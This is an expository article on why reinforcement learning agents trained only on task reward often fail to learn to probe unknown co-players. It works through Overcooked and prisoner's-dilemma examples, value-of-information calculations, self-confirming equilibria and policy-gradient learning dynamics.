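# Why task reward alone often fails to teach agents to probe unknown co-players

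## What is an agent asked to do when it meets an unknown co-player?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Much of the research concerns games with several players, where an agent often has to play with someone whose habits it does not know. Finding out those habits usually takes time or loses the agent points. Agents trained on the game's own score often never learn to do it, even in games where it would raise their score overall.

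*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes together. A counter divides the kitchen, and neither cook can cross it, so they pass ingredients and plates over the top. The cook on the left makes the dishes and the cook on the right delivers them. The game has six ingredients and nine recipes, and the right-hand cook has a favourite recipe and handles only the ingredients and dishes that fit it. A wall also separates an upper room from a lower one, and each cook sees only the objects in the room where it stands. A left-hand cook with a new partner may therefore have to walk into the lower room to see which ingredients the partner picks up there. The walk itself earns no reward and uses up steps that could have gone into chopping, but it gives the cook a better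 idea of which dish to make.

### The terms and the objective

The left-hand cook is the ego agent, the only agent whose behaviour training can change. Any other agent is a co-player, whether partner or opponent (Ma and colleagues write "peer"). A co-player type is one of the strategies a co-player may follow. In the kitchen, a type consists of a favourite recipe and two numbers, one for how the partner chooses between equally short paths and one for how often it acts at random.

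An episode is one full game. An adaptation run is a fixed number of consecutive episodes with the same co-player, which is five in the kitchen game. The ego agent keeps its memory between episodes, and its context is everything it has observed and done so far in the run. The game is partially observable, meaning that the ego agent can't observe everything that is going on, such as what happens in the partner's half of the lower room. A probe is an action or series of actions whose main value is what it reveals about the co-player, such as the walk to the lower room.

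What the agent has to maximise is the total score over the whole run:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\psi \sim P}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} r_{n,t}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in a given context. The co-player's type is $\psi$, drawn at random from the distribution $P$ at the start of a run. The run has $N$ episodes, episode $n$ has $T_n$ time steps, and $r_{n,t}$ is the task reward (the reward from the game itself) at step $t$ of episode $n$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the type and all other randomness, including both players' random choices.

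The formula has no term for information. An agent that works out its partner's favourite recipe and then cooks the wrong dish earns nothing for what it learned. The formula also counts the first episode as fully as the last, so any reward the ego agent loses by probing lowers its score. Some research does not count reward from the first $K$ episodes, and *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) includes this $K$ in its objective. If $K$ is large enough, the agent can explore without lowering its score. The objective above is the case $K=0$. The length of the run also matters, because a short run leaves little time to use what a probe reveals.

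In practice, training usually maximises a discounted version of this sum. Ma and colleagues multiply each reward by $\gamma^{t'}$, where $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $t'$ counts the steps since the start of the run. A reward a hundred steps later therefore carries about 37% as much weight ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The count does not reset between episodes, so rewards in later episodes still contribute to the value of an early action, though less than immediate rewards would.

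### How the agent learns, and where it keeps what it learns

The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. In the most common family of methods, policy gradients, the program plays a batch of runs with its current weights. For each action it took, it adds up the rewards that followed. This sum is the action's return. It then compares the return with an estimate of what it could have expected at that point. The difference is the advantage $A$, positive if things went better than expected. The weights then move in the direction

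$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid C_{n,t})\, A_{n,t}\right]$$

where $a_{n,t}$ is the action and $C_{n,t}$ the context at that moment. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points towards weights that make the action more likely, and the advantage sets how far to go, or turns the step around if the action did worse than expected.

What an agent is trained to do depends a good deal on which rewards enter the return. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on single-player tasks such as Minesweeper, with up to three attempts at each puzzle. They credited each action with the reward from the rest of its attempt, plus the reward from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further on. A point at the very start of the third attempt thus counts 0.36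 towards an action in the first. If that factor were zero, an action would get credit only for reward in its own attempt. A cook trained this way who visited the lower room in episode one and served the right dish in episode two would get no credit for the visit.

Even with the right return, the estimate comes only from actions the agent took. If the agent never visits the lower room in a batch of runs, the batch holds no direct evidence of what a visit is worth.

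All this adjusts weights slowly, over millions of steps, but the ego agent has only five episodes to adjust to a new partner. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) splits learning into two loops. During training, an outer loop draws one co-player after another from a pool, plays an adaptation run with each, and updates the weights to raise the average total reward. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new co-player through changes in its memory, a process researchers call the inner loop. In RL², one of the standard methods that Beck and colleagues describe, the memory is the internal state of a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. The program resets those numbers at the start of each run but keeps them between episodes within a run. The same weights can therefore produce different behaviour with a partner who has been picking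 up carrots than with one who has been picking up onions.

Other kinds of memory serve the same purpose. Ma and colleagues' agent turns each observation and action into a vector and averages the vectors within and across episodes. Jiang and colleagues' language models keep a text record of earlier attempts, along with their own written reflections on what went wrong.

Training an agent with memory against a frozen pool of partners is current practice. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent Overcooked agent this way, using many kitchen layouts as well as many partners, and also trained it to predict the game's next state. They then paired the agent with 73 human players for a single 200-step game each, so any adaptation had to happen within one episode. Their training objective again averages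 task reward over partners.

### The co-player as a hidden variable

An unknown co-player with a fixed strategy poses the same mathematical problem as an unknown maze or machine. The partner's strategy and the rules of the kitchen together form an environment that responds to the ego agent's actions with certain probabilities. A partner who prefers another recipe makes a different environment. One of these environments is drawn at random at the start of the run and stays the same until the end, and the ego agent is never told which one it is in. The co-player's type is therefore a hidden variable of the task. Beck and colleagues treat meta-RL in general this way, with a whole run as one long episode of a partially observable problem whose hidden state includes the identity of the task.

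An agent that faces a hidden variable can keep a belief, a probability for each co-player type given the context so far. Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(\psi) = \frac{b_t(\psi)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid \psi, C_t, a_t)}{\sum_{\psi'} b_t(\psi')\; p(o_{t+1} \mid \psi', C_t, a_t)}$$

The new belief in type $\psi$ is the old belief times the probability that a co-player of this type would have produced the new observation $o_{t+1}$, rescaled so that the beliefs across all types add up to one.

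As an invented example, suppose the nine recipes are equally likely at first and three of them use carrots. During a visit, a partner with a carrot recipe picks up a carrot with probability 0.3, and any other partner does so by accident with probability 0.02. If the ego agent walks in and sees the partner take a carrot, its belief in each carrot recipe rises from 11% to about 29%, and its belief in each of the others falls to about 2%. The agent can now be fairly confident that the recipe uses carrots, but it can't tell which of the three it is. Had it stayed in the upper room, its belief in every recipe would still be about 11%, unless the partner's behaviour there revealed something about the recipe.

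The state of the game together with the belief is the hyper-state. Two moments can have every cook and every onion in the same place and still be different hyper-states, because in one of them the ego agent knows what its partner wants. The best action may differ accordingly: fetch a carrot in one, go and look in the other. (In a partially observable kitchen the ego agent is also unsure about objects it cannot see, so a full belief has to cover those as well as the type.)

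*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) uses a framework called Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning. The agent starts with a prior distribution over the other agents' strategies and updates it with each observation. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over hyper-states, which combine the state of the environment with the agent's current beliefs. Computing this policy involves averaging over what each action might reveal and what the agent would then do with that knowledge. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore gathers information exactly when doing so raises the reward it can expect within the time it has.

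So the task objective rewards gathering useful information, even though it has no separate term for information. If visiting the lower room leads to enough extra dishes, the policy that makes the visit has the higher $J(\pi)$ without an exploration bonus (an extra training reward for novelty or information). An agent that doesn't probe in such a game has not found the best policy for the reward it was given.

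Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly for any but the smallest games, because there are far too many possible beliefs. Meta-RL offers a way to approximate it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that a meta-trained agent's memory comes to work as a running summary of its observations, holding what a Bayesian reasoner would need from them. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on prediction problems and on bandits, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones, and the internal workings of the two were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other. This is good evidence that ordinary training on reward can produce an agent that weighs information properly, but it is weaker evidence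 about the kitchen. In a standard bandit, every choice gives both a reward and information, and an untrained agent that picks at random will soon try all the options. An agent acting at random is less likely to walk to a room that gives no reward.

### Co-players that react or learn

The hidden-variable treatment requires the co-player's strategy to stay fixed, but its behaviour can still change. A partner who cooperates only as long as others do will change its behaviour during a game, but it follows the same rule throughout, and that rule can serve as its type. Zintgraf and colleagues allow for such co-players, but they reset the co-players' memory at the start of each game and do not consider co-players that keep learning from one game to the next. One could in principle extend the prior to cover other agents' learning algorithms, but this would make both inference and planning even harder.

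Trouble starts when the co-player has itself learned to exploit adaptation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game of 100 rounds in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. One agent trained only against simple fixed strategies and learned to identify its opponent and respond well within a single episode. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion: it steered the adaptive agent into cooperating on unequal terms and took the larger share. The adaptive agent had in effect learned to expect opponents with fixed habits, and its readiness to respond to what it saw was the thing the newcomer exploited. (When two such extortionists trained against each other, they moved towards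 cooperation.)

Most work on probing avoids this complication. Ma and colleagues train against co-players whose policies never change. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a study of cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, also holds the partner's policy fixed, so only one side adapts. Such experiments provide little evidence about opponents who notice a probe and respond to it.

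### Two kinds of exploration

The word "exploration" covers two activities here. During training, the agent has to try many strategies to discover which ones earn the most reward. After training, it may have to probe each new co-player it meets. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses "meta-exploration" for the search during training and "task-exploration" for the investigation of a new task.

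In one example, a treasure is hidden in tall grass, in a new place each time. An agent can search the grass until it stumbles on the treasure, or it can climb a mountain, see where the treasure lies and walk straight there. Both are ways of investigating a new task, and climbing is better on average, although it takes more effort at the start. The agent can discover this only if it climbs often enough during training, with the treasure in many different places, to learn to interpret what it sees from the top.

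Low scores while the agent tries out strategies in training don't matter as long as the final policy is good, but a probe after training lowers the score that counts. Random movement in training also can't replace the skill of probing. A cook that wanders into the lower room by accident and then makes the same dish as before has explored the kitchen but learned nothing usable about its partner.

In the cases that matter here, the agent explores too little during training to ever learn to probe. In Ma and colleagues' kitchen, agents without a reward for identifying the partner soon settled on never visiting the lower room. They had visited it too rarely, or made use of the visit too rarely, for its value to show up in their returns.

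## When is a probe worth what it costs?

An agent that never walks into the lower room may be making a mistake, or the walk may not be worth the time. The walk is worthwhile if what the agent sees there lets it earn more additional reward before the run ends than it gives up by going.

To work out when a Bayes-optimal agent would probe, one has to measure information in the same units as the task reward. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, use a classical measure called the value of information, which is the improvement an agent can expect in its later decisions thanks to what it finds out. For a probe with possible results $o$, one can write it as

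$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{x} V(x \mid b_o)\right] - \max_{x} V(x \mid b)$$

Here $x$ is a way of playing the rest of the run, $b$ is the agent's belief without the probe, and $b_o$ is its belief after seeing result $o$. $V(x \mid b)$ is the task reward the agent can expect from $x$ under belief $b$. The agent chooses $x$ after seeing the result in the first term, and without seeing it in the second.

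If a probe does nothing but reveal information, its value of information can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the result. The value is zero if no possible result would change what the agent does next. The probe is worth making when its value of information, measured in task reward, exceeds the task reward the agent gives up by probing instead of making the best move it already knows.

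### Five episodes, four types

Suppose a run lasts five episodes and the partner is one of four equally likely types. The ego agent has a default way of playing that earns 0.4 per episode with any partner. It also has one tailored response for each type, which earns 1 per episode with that type and 0 with the others. Once the agent chooses a response, it must keep that response for the rest of the run. Before choosing a response, it can use the first episode to probe, which earns nothing but reveals the partner's type.

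Ordinary play earns 5 × 0.4 = 2 over the five episodes. Picking a tailored response without probing earns 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 on average. Probing earns 0 in the first episode and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 4.

The value of information gives the same answer. After the probe, four episodes remain. An informed agent earns 4 in them and an uninformed one earns at best 1.6, so the information is worth 2.4. The probe costs the 0.4 that ordinary play would have earned in the first episode. The net gain is 2, which is the difference between the two totals. (All this assumes that the agent knows how to use the answer. One that hasn't learned this yet gets much less from the same probe.)

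The rule about keeping one response is meant to prevent trial and error. Without it, the agent could try the tailored responses in turn until one worked. This would earn 3.5 on average, which is much better than ordinary play but worse than the probe.

Without discounting, probing earns more than ordinary play if the run lasts at least two episodes. Over $N$ episodes, probing earns $N-1$ and ordinary play earns $0.4N$, so probing earns less in a single episode (0 against 0.4) but more over two (1 against 0.8). Discounting has much the same effect as shortening the run. If each episode counts only $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, probing earns more over two episodes only when $\gamma$ is above two thirds, while over five episodes $\gamma$ only has to be above about 0.41.

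Whether to probe also depends on what the agent already believes. If it is 90% sure of the partner's type before the run starts, it can play the matching response straight away and expect 4.5, against 4 for probing. The two options are equal at 80%, so an agent that is more confident than that should act on its guess, even though a probe would still teach it something.

### Weighing information without a separate probing phase

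Most games don't divide neatly into an episode for finding out and four for earning. A single move may earn some reward, reveal something about the partner and also change what the partner does next. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, handle all of this with one pair of equations, which in shortened form are

$$Q(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(b') \mid a, b\,\right], \qquad V(b) = \max_a Q(a,b)$$

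In their model, $b$ contains the agent's beliefs about the game's rules and payoffs and the other players' strategies, along with the current state and as much of the history as the agent needs to predict the others. After action $a$, the agent sees what happened and its belief becomes $b'$. If $b'$ allows better choices than $b$ did, $V(b')$ is higher, and $a$ gets the credit.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier approximate the solution in two ways. One of their methods looks a single step ahead at how the agent's belief would change and then treats it as fixed. The other estimates how much the agent would gain from learning the true value $q$ of one action:

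$$\mathrm{gain}_a(q) = \begin{cases} Q(a_2) - q & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } q < Q(a_2) \\ q - Q(a_1) & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } q > Q(a_1) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_1$ is the action that currently looks best and $a_2$ is the second best. The agent gains only if what it learns would change its decision, either because $a_1$ turns out worse than $a_2$ or because some other action turns out better than $a_1$. In the five-episode example, $a_1$ is ordinary play, which is worth 0.4 an episode. Learning that a particular tailored response is worth 1 with this partner would gain 0.6 an episode, and learning that it is worth 0 would gain nothing. The response is worth 1 a quarter of the time, so the expected gain is 0.15 an episode.

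They tested both methods on a game in which two learning agents each choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff as each other. Each agent gets 10 if both pick the first action or both pick the third, and 2 if both pick the second. If one picks the first and the other picks the third, both receive a penalty. All other combinations give 0. Earlier researchers had designed methods that steer agents towards the payoff of 10. With a penalty of 20, three of those methods reached it in nearly all of 30 runs, but they incurred so many penalties along the way that their total discounted reward was lower than that of the Bayesian agents.

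With a penalty of 100, Bayesian agents that started with good information about the possible payoffs usually failed to coordinate on the 10 and settled for the 2 (in 22 of 30 runs with one method and 23 with the other). They were supposed to maximise discounted reward, though, and they earned much more of it than two rival methods that reached the 10 every time. The Bayesian methods are only approximate, and with the smaller penalty and heavier discounting, a general-purpose learning method with no model of information value did better than one of them.

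More patient agents also did better in another game, where the large payoff came only after both agents had made the right choice several times in a row. The Bayesian agents found the best joint policy in 7 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.99 and in 3 of 30 with a factor of 0.75.

### Partners that retaliate

A probe can change how the partner behaves afterwards, so the agent may lose more than the reward it gives up while probing. Suppose that in the five-episode example the probe offends the partner with probability $r$, and that the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run if the partner is offended, whichever response it picks. Probing then earns $4(1-r)$ on average, which beats the 2 from ordinary play only if $r$ is below 0.5.

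For a run of $N$ episodes, the break-even is at $r = 1 - 0.4N/(N-1)$:

| Episodes in the run | Ordinary play earns | Probing earns if nobody retaliates | Probing pays if $r$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | never pays |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 40 | 99 | 0.60 |

Lengthening the run helps less and less. The agent loses the 0.4 only once, so that loss hardly matters over a long run, but permanent retaliation reduces its reward in every remaining episode. If $r$ is 0.6 or more, no run is long enough to make the probe worthwhile.

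Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, built an agent that learns a model of its rival and explores the rival's behaviour to exploit it in later encounters. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agent did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and exploring improved its results significantly. In *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) gave the agent a set of possible opponent models, each with a probability. The agent looks ahead and judges each action by its long-run contribution to both expected reward and knowledge of the opponent's strategy. If some of the models retaliate, the agent can recognise the risk of a trial defection before making one.

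The value of a probe depends heavily on which models are in the set, as a small calculation shows. In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating throughout earns 60 against any opponent that cooperates as long as its partner does. (This leaves aside defecting in the last round, which no opponent can punish.) To test the opponent, the agent could defect in the first round, cooperate in the second, and observe the opponent's second move.

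Against an opponent that always cooperates, the test earns 98 over the match, because the agent learns that it can defect for the remaining 18 rounds without punishment. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the agent loses a little in the second round and then returns to mutual cooperation, for a total of 59. If the opponent must be one of these two, the test is worth making once the chance that it always cooperates reaches about 3%. If the alternative to the cooperator is instead an opponent that defects forever after a single defection, the agent ends up with 23 against that opponent, and the chance of facing the cooperator has to be about 49% before the test is worth making.

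Opponents of this last kind, called grim reciprocators, appear in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for agents that have to play with unfamiliar others. "Hair-trigger" reciprocators turn on the agent after one defection, and "two-strikes" ones after the second. An agent could get away with defecting once against the two-strikes kind, but it can't know beforehand which kind it has met, and defecting against a hair-trigger partner ruins the rest of the episode. The paper therefore recommends simply cooperating.

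This problem sets co-players apart from most other things an agent might want to learn about. Fields such as active learning and experimental design also study how to choose informative questions, but they usually assume that experimenters know in advance what they give up by asking each question and what answers are possible. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that what an agent gives up in the long term by testing another agent is unknown at the start. It also notes that researchers had paid little attention to safe exploration of other agents since Carmel and Markovitch raised it, and that the available look-ahead methods become intractable in complex settings because the computation they need grows exponentially. With two players and two actions each, every round has four possible outcomes, so a naive search ten rounds deep must consider more than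 a million sequences. Look-ahead also covers only the reactions included in the agent's models, so a trial defection will look harmless if none of those models includes retaliation.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Suppose an agent estimates that $r$ is 0.9, when in fact no partner ever retaliates. It expects to earn 0.4 over the five episodes by probing and 2 by ordinary play, so it plays the ordinary way. It then earns 0.4 in every episode, as it expected. Because it never probes, it never sees evidence that its estimate of $r$ is wrong.

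Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this kind of situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others. These beliefs are correct about the situations that arise during play, called the path of play, but may be wrong about situations that never arise. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, the players are also right about what would happen if one of them did something different.

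Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, explain that if players see everyone's complete strategy after each round, fairly simple learning rules guarantee that any steady state is a Nash equilibrium. In games that unfold move by move, players see the moves that others made but not what they would have done in other situations, so learning can settle into a steady state that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

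One would expect patient players to do better, since they can experiment now and use the result for years. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) models players who meet random opponents, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and see only what happens in their own matches. If they live long and are very patient, their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The calculation is the same as in the five-episode example, but over a lifetime of matches instead of a single run.

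But patience doesn't get rid of every false belief. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) gives an example from the Code of Hammurabi. A man accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and he got the accuser's house. The law discourages false accusations only if people believe that the river drowns the guilty more often than the innocent. Why use such an elaborate procedure instead of telling everyone that lightning strikes criminals?

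People would soon have found out about the lightning. Young, patient and rational people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, and most would discover that crime made no difference to their chances of being struck. To find out about the river, someone has to make a false accusation, which is possible only after a crime. If the law works, crimes are rare, and an accuser who learned the truth would wait a long time for a chance to use it, so the experiment isn't worth the risk and the belief survives. In the model, patient players learn that a belief is false if it concerns events one step away from normal play, but false beliefs about events at least two steps away can last.

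The same paper has an example closer to cooperation between agents. Three players move in turn, and each can stop the game or pass. Whoever stops it gets 1 and the others get nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would pass, but the second wrongly expects the third to stop, so it plans to stop first. The first player knows this and stops at once. All three would be better off if the second player learned the truth. But the second player hardly ever gets a turn, and even then it would have to pass to see what the third does. According to the paper's main result, the second player's mistake and the early stop can persist even if everyone is patient and rational.

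These economic models are a useful but limited comparison for trained agents. They assume that players work out what an experiment would be worth before deciding whether to run it. An agent trained by policy gradients never makes that calculation, so it could get stuck in situations where a rational player would experiment.

### Choosing what to observe

Could an agent make up for a lack of probing by watching its co-player for longer? Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that this sometimes fails even with unlimited data. They study games between a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a policy, and the follower sees it and responds. The leader knows its own reward but has to work out the follower's reward from the follower's responses, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. The follower picks response $y$ with probability

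$$\nu(y) \propto \exp\left(\eta \sum_{a} \mu(a)\, r_2(a,y)\right)$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the probability the leader gives to action $a$, $r_2$ is the follower's reward, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the follower favours the better response.

If the leader sticks to one policy, it sees only how the follower responds to that policy. Two followers with different rewards can respond identically to it but very differently to another. Bergerault and colleagues show that in some games, no fixed policy gives the leader enough information, however long it watches. No learning method can then guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader ends up within a certain fixed distance of its best possible score.

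The remedy is for the leader to change policies on purpose. After a warm-up phase, the algorithm repeatedly finds the reward function that best fits all the responses so far, picks the leader policy whose response would add the most information to those data, plays it, and records the response. After $K$ interactions, the expected shortfall from the best score is of the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown quantities in the follower's reward. Four times as many interactions therefore roughly halve the shortfall. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

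One of their test games is an almost pure case of a probe competing with a safe routine. The leader has $m$ actions, and the follower has two responses. Every leader action except the first is safe, giving the leader a payoff of 3/4 whatever the follower does, but reveals nothing. The first action gives the leader 1 if the follower picks its second response and 0 otherwise. The follower gains from that response only when the leader takes the first action, and the leader doesn't know how large that gain is.

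With the values used in the experiment, a follower facing the first action picks the second response about 88% of the time. The first action therefore yields 0.88 on average and is the best choice. But a leader that believed the follower was indifferent would expect only 0.5 from that action, stay with a safe one, and never see evidence that could correct that belief.

The active algorithm quickly learned the follower's reward in this game. One simpler method picked a random policy and kept it, and another picked a new random policy each round. Both struggled to find useful information and fell further behind as the number of leader actions grew. The formula above explains why. A leader that spreads its choices evenly over ten actions uses the informative one only a tenth of the time, and the follower then picks the second response 55% of the time. An indifferent follower would pick it 50%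 of the time, so someone who sees only single responses needs many of them to tell the two apart.

Bergerault and colleagues also tried the method on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, in which rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules and poachers among 23 places. The active method matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that could sample from an expert player. Its advantage over the expert-based methods was small for the patrol objective used in training and larger when the rangers applied what they had learned to other objectives.

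The algorithm's score, however, depends only on the policy it recommends at the end. Bad rounds during learning don't lower the leader's score, so this is closer to the setting where early episodes don't count than to the full-run objective. The follower also responds to each new policy without regard to the leader's earlier ones.

Suppose the leader in the test game thinks the follower is equally likely to be indifferent or to have the reward used in the experiment. Trying the first action once then earns about 0.06 less on average than a safe action. Knowing which follower it faces would be worth about 0.065 in every later round. A single response is weak evidence, so probing would be worthwhile over many rounds but not over a few.

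### When not probing is the right choice

If an agent never probes, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether anything has gone wrong. In the five-episode example, an agent that always plays the ordinary way earns 0.4 an episode, or 2 in total, whether partners never retaliate or do so with probability 0.6. If they never retaliate, it could have earned 4. If they retaliate with probability 0.6, probing would earn only 1.6 in total, so the agent is already doing the best it can, and the training that led it there has worked.

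To tell whether an agent is right not to probe, someone has to find a policy that does probe and compare the two policies' total task reward over the whole run, including any reward lost by probing. Both policies have to face the same distribution of partners, because a routine can be right for the partners in training and wrong for those the agent meets later. In a very small game, one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy and compare the agent's policy with that.

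Comparing agents only on the last episode can make probing look worthwhile even when it lowers total reward. If partners retaliate with probability 0.55, an agent that probes earns 0.45 on average in the fifth and last episode, while one that plays the ordinary way earns 0.4. But over all five episodes, the probing agent earns 1.8 on average and the ordinary agent earns 2.

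## Why does training turn an agent away from probing?

A probe helps only if the agent can use what it reveals, and at the start of training the agent can't. For example, a cook that sees its partner pick up a carrot doesn't yet know that it should make a dish with carrots. It can learn this only from runs in which it went to look, so it has to start probing before probing raises its reward.

The five-episode game is small enough to work this out exactly. Ordinary play earns 0.4 an episode, a probe uses up the first episode and earns nothing, and a tailored response then earns 1 in each of the other four episodes if it fits the partner and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent probes and $q$ the probability that it picks the right response after a probe. The expected return is

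$$J(p,q) = 4pq + 2(1-p)$$

(This leaves out guessing a response without probing, which earns only 1.25.) The slopes of $J$ show which way training pushes each probability:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 4q - 2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 4p$$

An untrained agent picks among the four responses at random, so $q$ is 1/4. A run with a probe then returns 1 on average, and a run without one returns 2. The slope of the average return in $p$ is therefore −1, so training makes probing rarer. The slope in $q$ is positive, so training also improves the agent's responses, but only in proportion to $p$. As the agent probes less, its responses improve more slowly, and probing remains the worse choice for longer.

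If $p$ falls to zero while $q$ is still below 1/2, the agent is at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. A little more probing lowers the return, and responding better to probes changes nothing because the agent never probes. The best policy, with $p = q = 1$, earns 4, but the agent's return may have to fall before it gets there. For example, with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.4$ the agent earns 1.8, less than it earns by never probing.

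*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes the same failure in meta-RL generally and gives two conditions for it. The highest total reward must require giving up some immediate reward, and this sacrifice must increase the total only if the agent then reliably exploits what it found. In the paper's example, a bandit's first arm always gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. An untrained agent that finds the best arm doesn't reliably return to it, so trying other arms lowers its total reward. Training then teaches it to stay with the first arm, and it never gets the practice at exploiting better arms that would have made trying the others worthwhile.

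### Longer runs don't remove the penalty

Over $N$ episodes, a run with a probe earns $(N-1)q$ and ordinary play earns $0.4N$. Probing breaks even at

$$q = \frac{0.4N}{N-1}$$

This threshold is 0.8 for two episodes, 0.5 for five, 0.44 for ten and 0.404 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.4, so an untrained agent, whose $q$ is 0.25, loses on average by probing, however long the run. Its average loss grows from 1 over five episodes to about 15 over a hundred, because the agent usually repeats a wrong response until the end. An agent that has learned to respond gains far more from probing in a longer run, but training starts with an agent that hasn't learned this.

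Suppose the agent could also go back to ordinary play after a probe. It would then earn 1.6 instead of 1, and the penalty for probing would shrink to 0.4. But after a probe, the tailored responses would earn less than ordinary play until $q$ passed 0.4, so training could teach the agent to ignore what it saw, which would make the probe worthless.

Training therefore escapes only if $q$ passes the break-even point before probing becomes so rare that the agent stops learning from it. Which happens first depends on how fast the two probabilities change.

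### Why rare actions are learned slowly

Most policies of this kind choose actions through a softmax. Each action has a score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the simplest case, a table with a separate logit $\theta(s,a)$ for every action in every state. The gradient is

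$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted return, $d(s)$ is how often the policy visits the state, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action there and $A(s,a)$ is its advantage. Because these factors multiply, an excellent action barely moves if the agent almost never picks it, and nothing moves much in a state the agent rarely visits. Probing suffers from both. The probe itself is rare, and the agent can practise its responses only in states that come after a probe.

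Mei and colleagues show how much this matters with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent initially picks them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Its average reward is about 0.15, so the first two actions have large advantages of about 0.85 and 0.75. Yet the second action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the first's, because the agent picks it five times as often. The policy moves towards the second action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. When the researchers swapped the two small probabilities, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates.

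Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this mechanism self-trapping. Once the agent nearly always picks the 0.9 action, occasional rewards of 0.1 can pull the average below 0.9. That action then looks slightly better than average, and training reinforces it at almost the full rate. The best action has a larger advantage but a tiny probability. In the five-episode game, badly used probes have the same effect as the 0.1 action. They pull the average below 2, which makes ordinary play look good.

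How far does probing fall before $q$ reaches 1/2? One can calculate this under some simplifying assumptions: one softmax chooses between probing and ordinary play, a separate softmax for each revealed type chooses among the four responses, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Dividing the rate of change of $p$ by that of $q$ and integrating shows that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{3}{q(1-q)}$$

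stays constant throughout training. As $q$ rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the last term shrinks from 16 to 12, so the first two terms together have to fall by 4. If $p$ is small to begin with, it shrinks by a factor of about 50.

| Probability of probing at the start | Probability when $q$ reaches 1/2 | Training time needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.23% | 18 |
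| 1% | 0.019% | about 220 |

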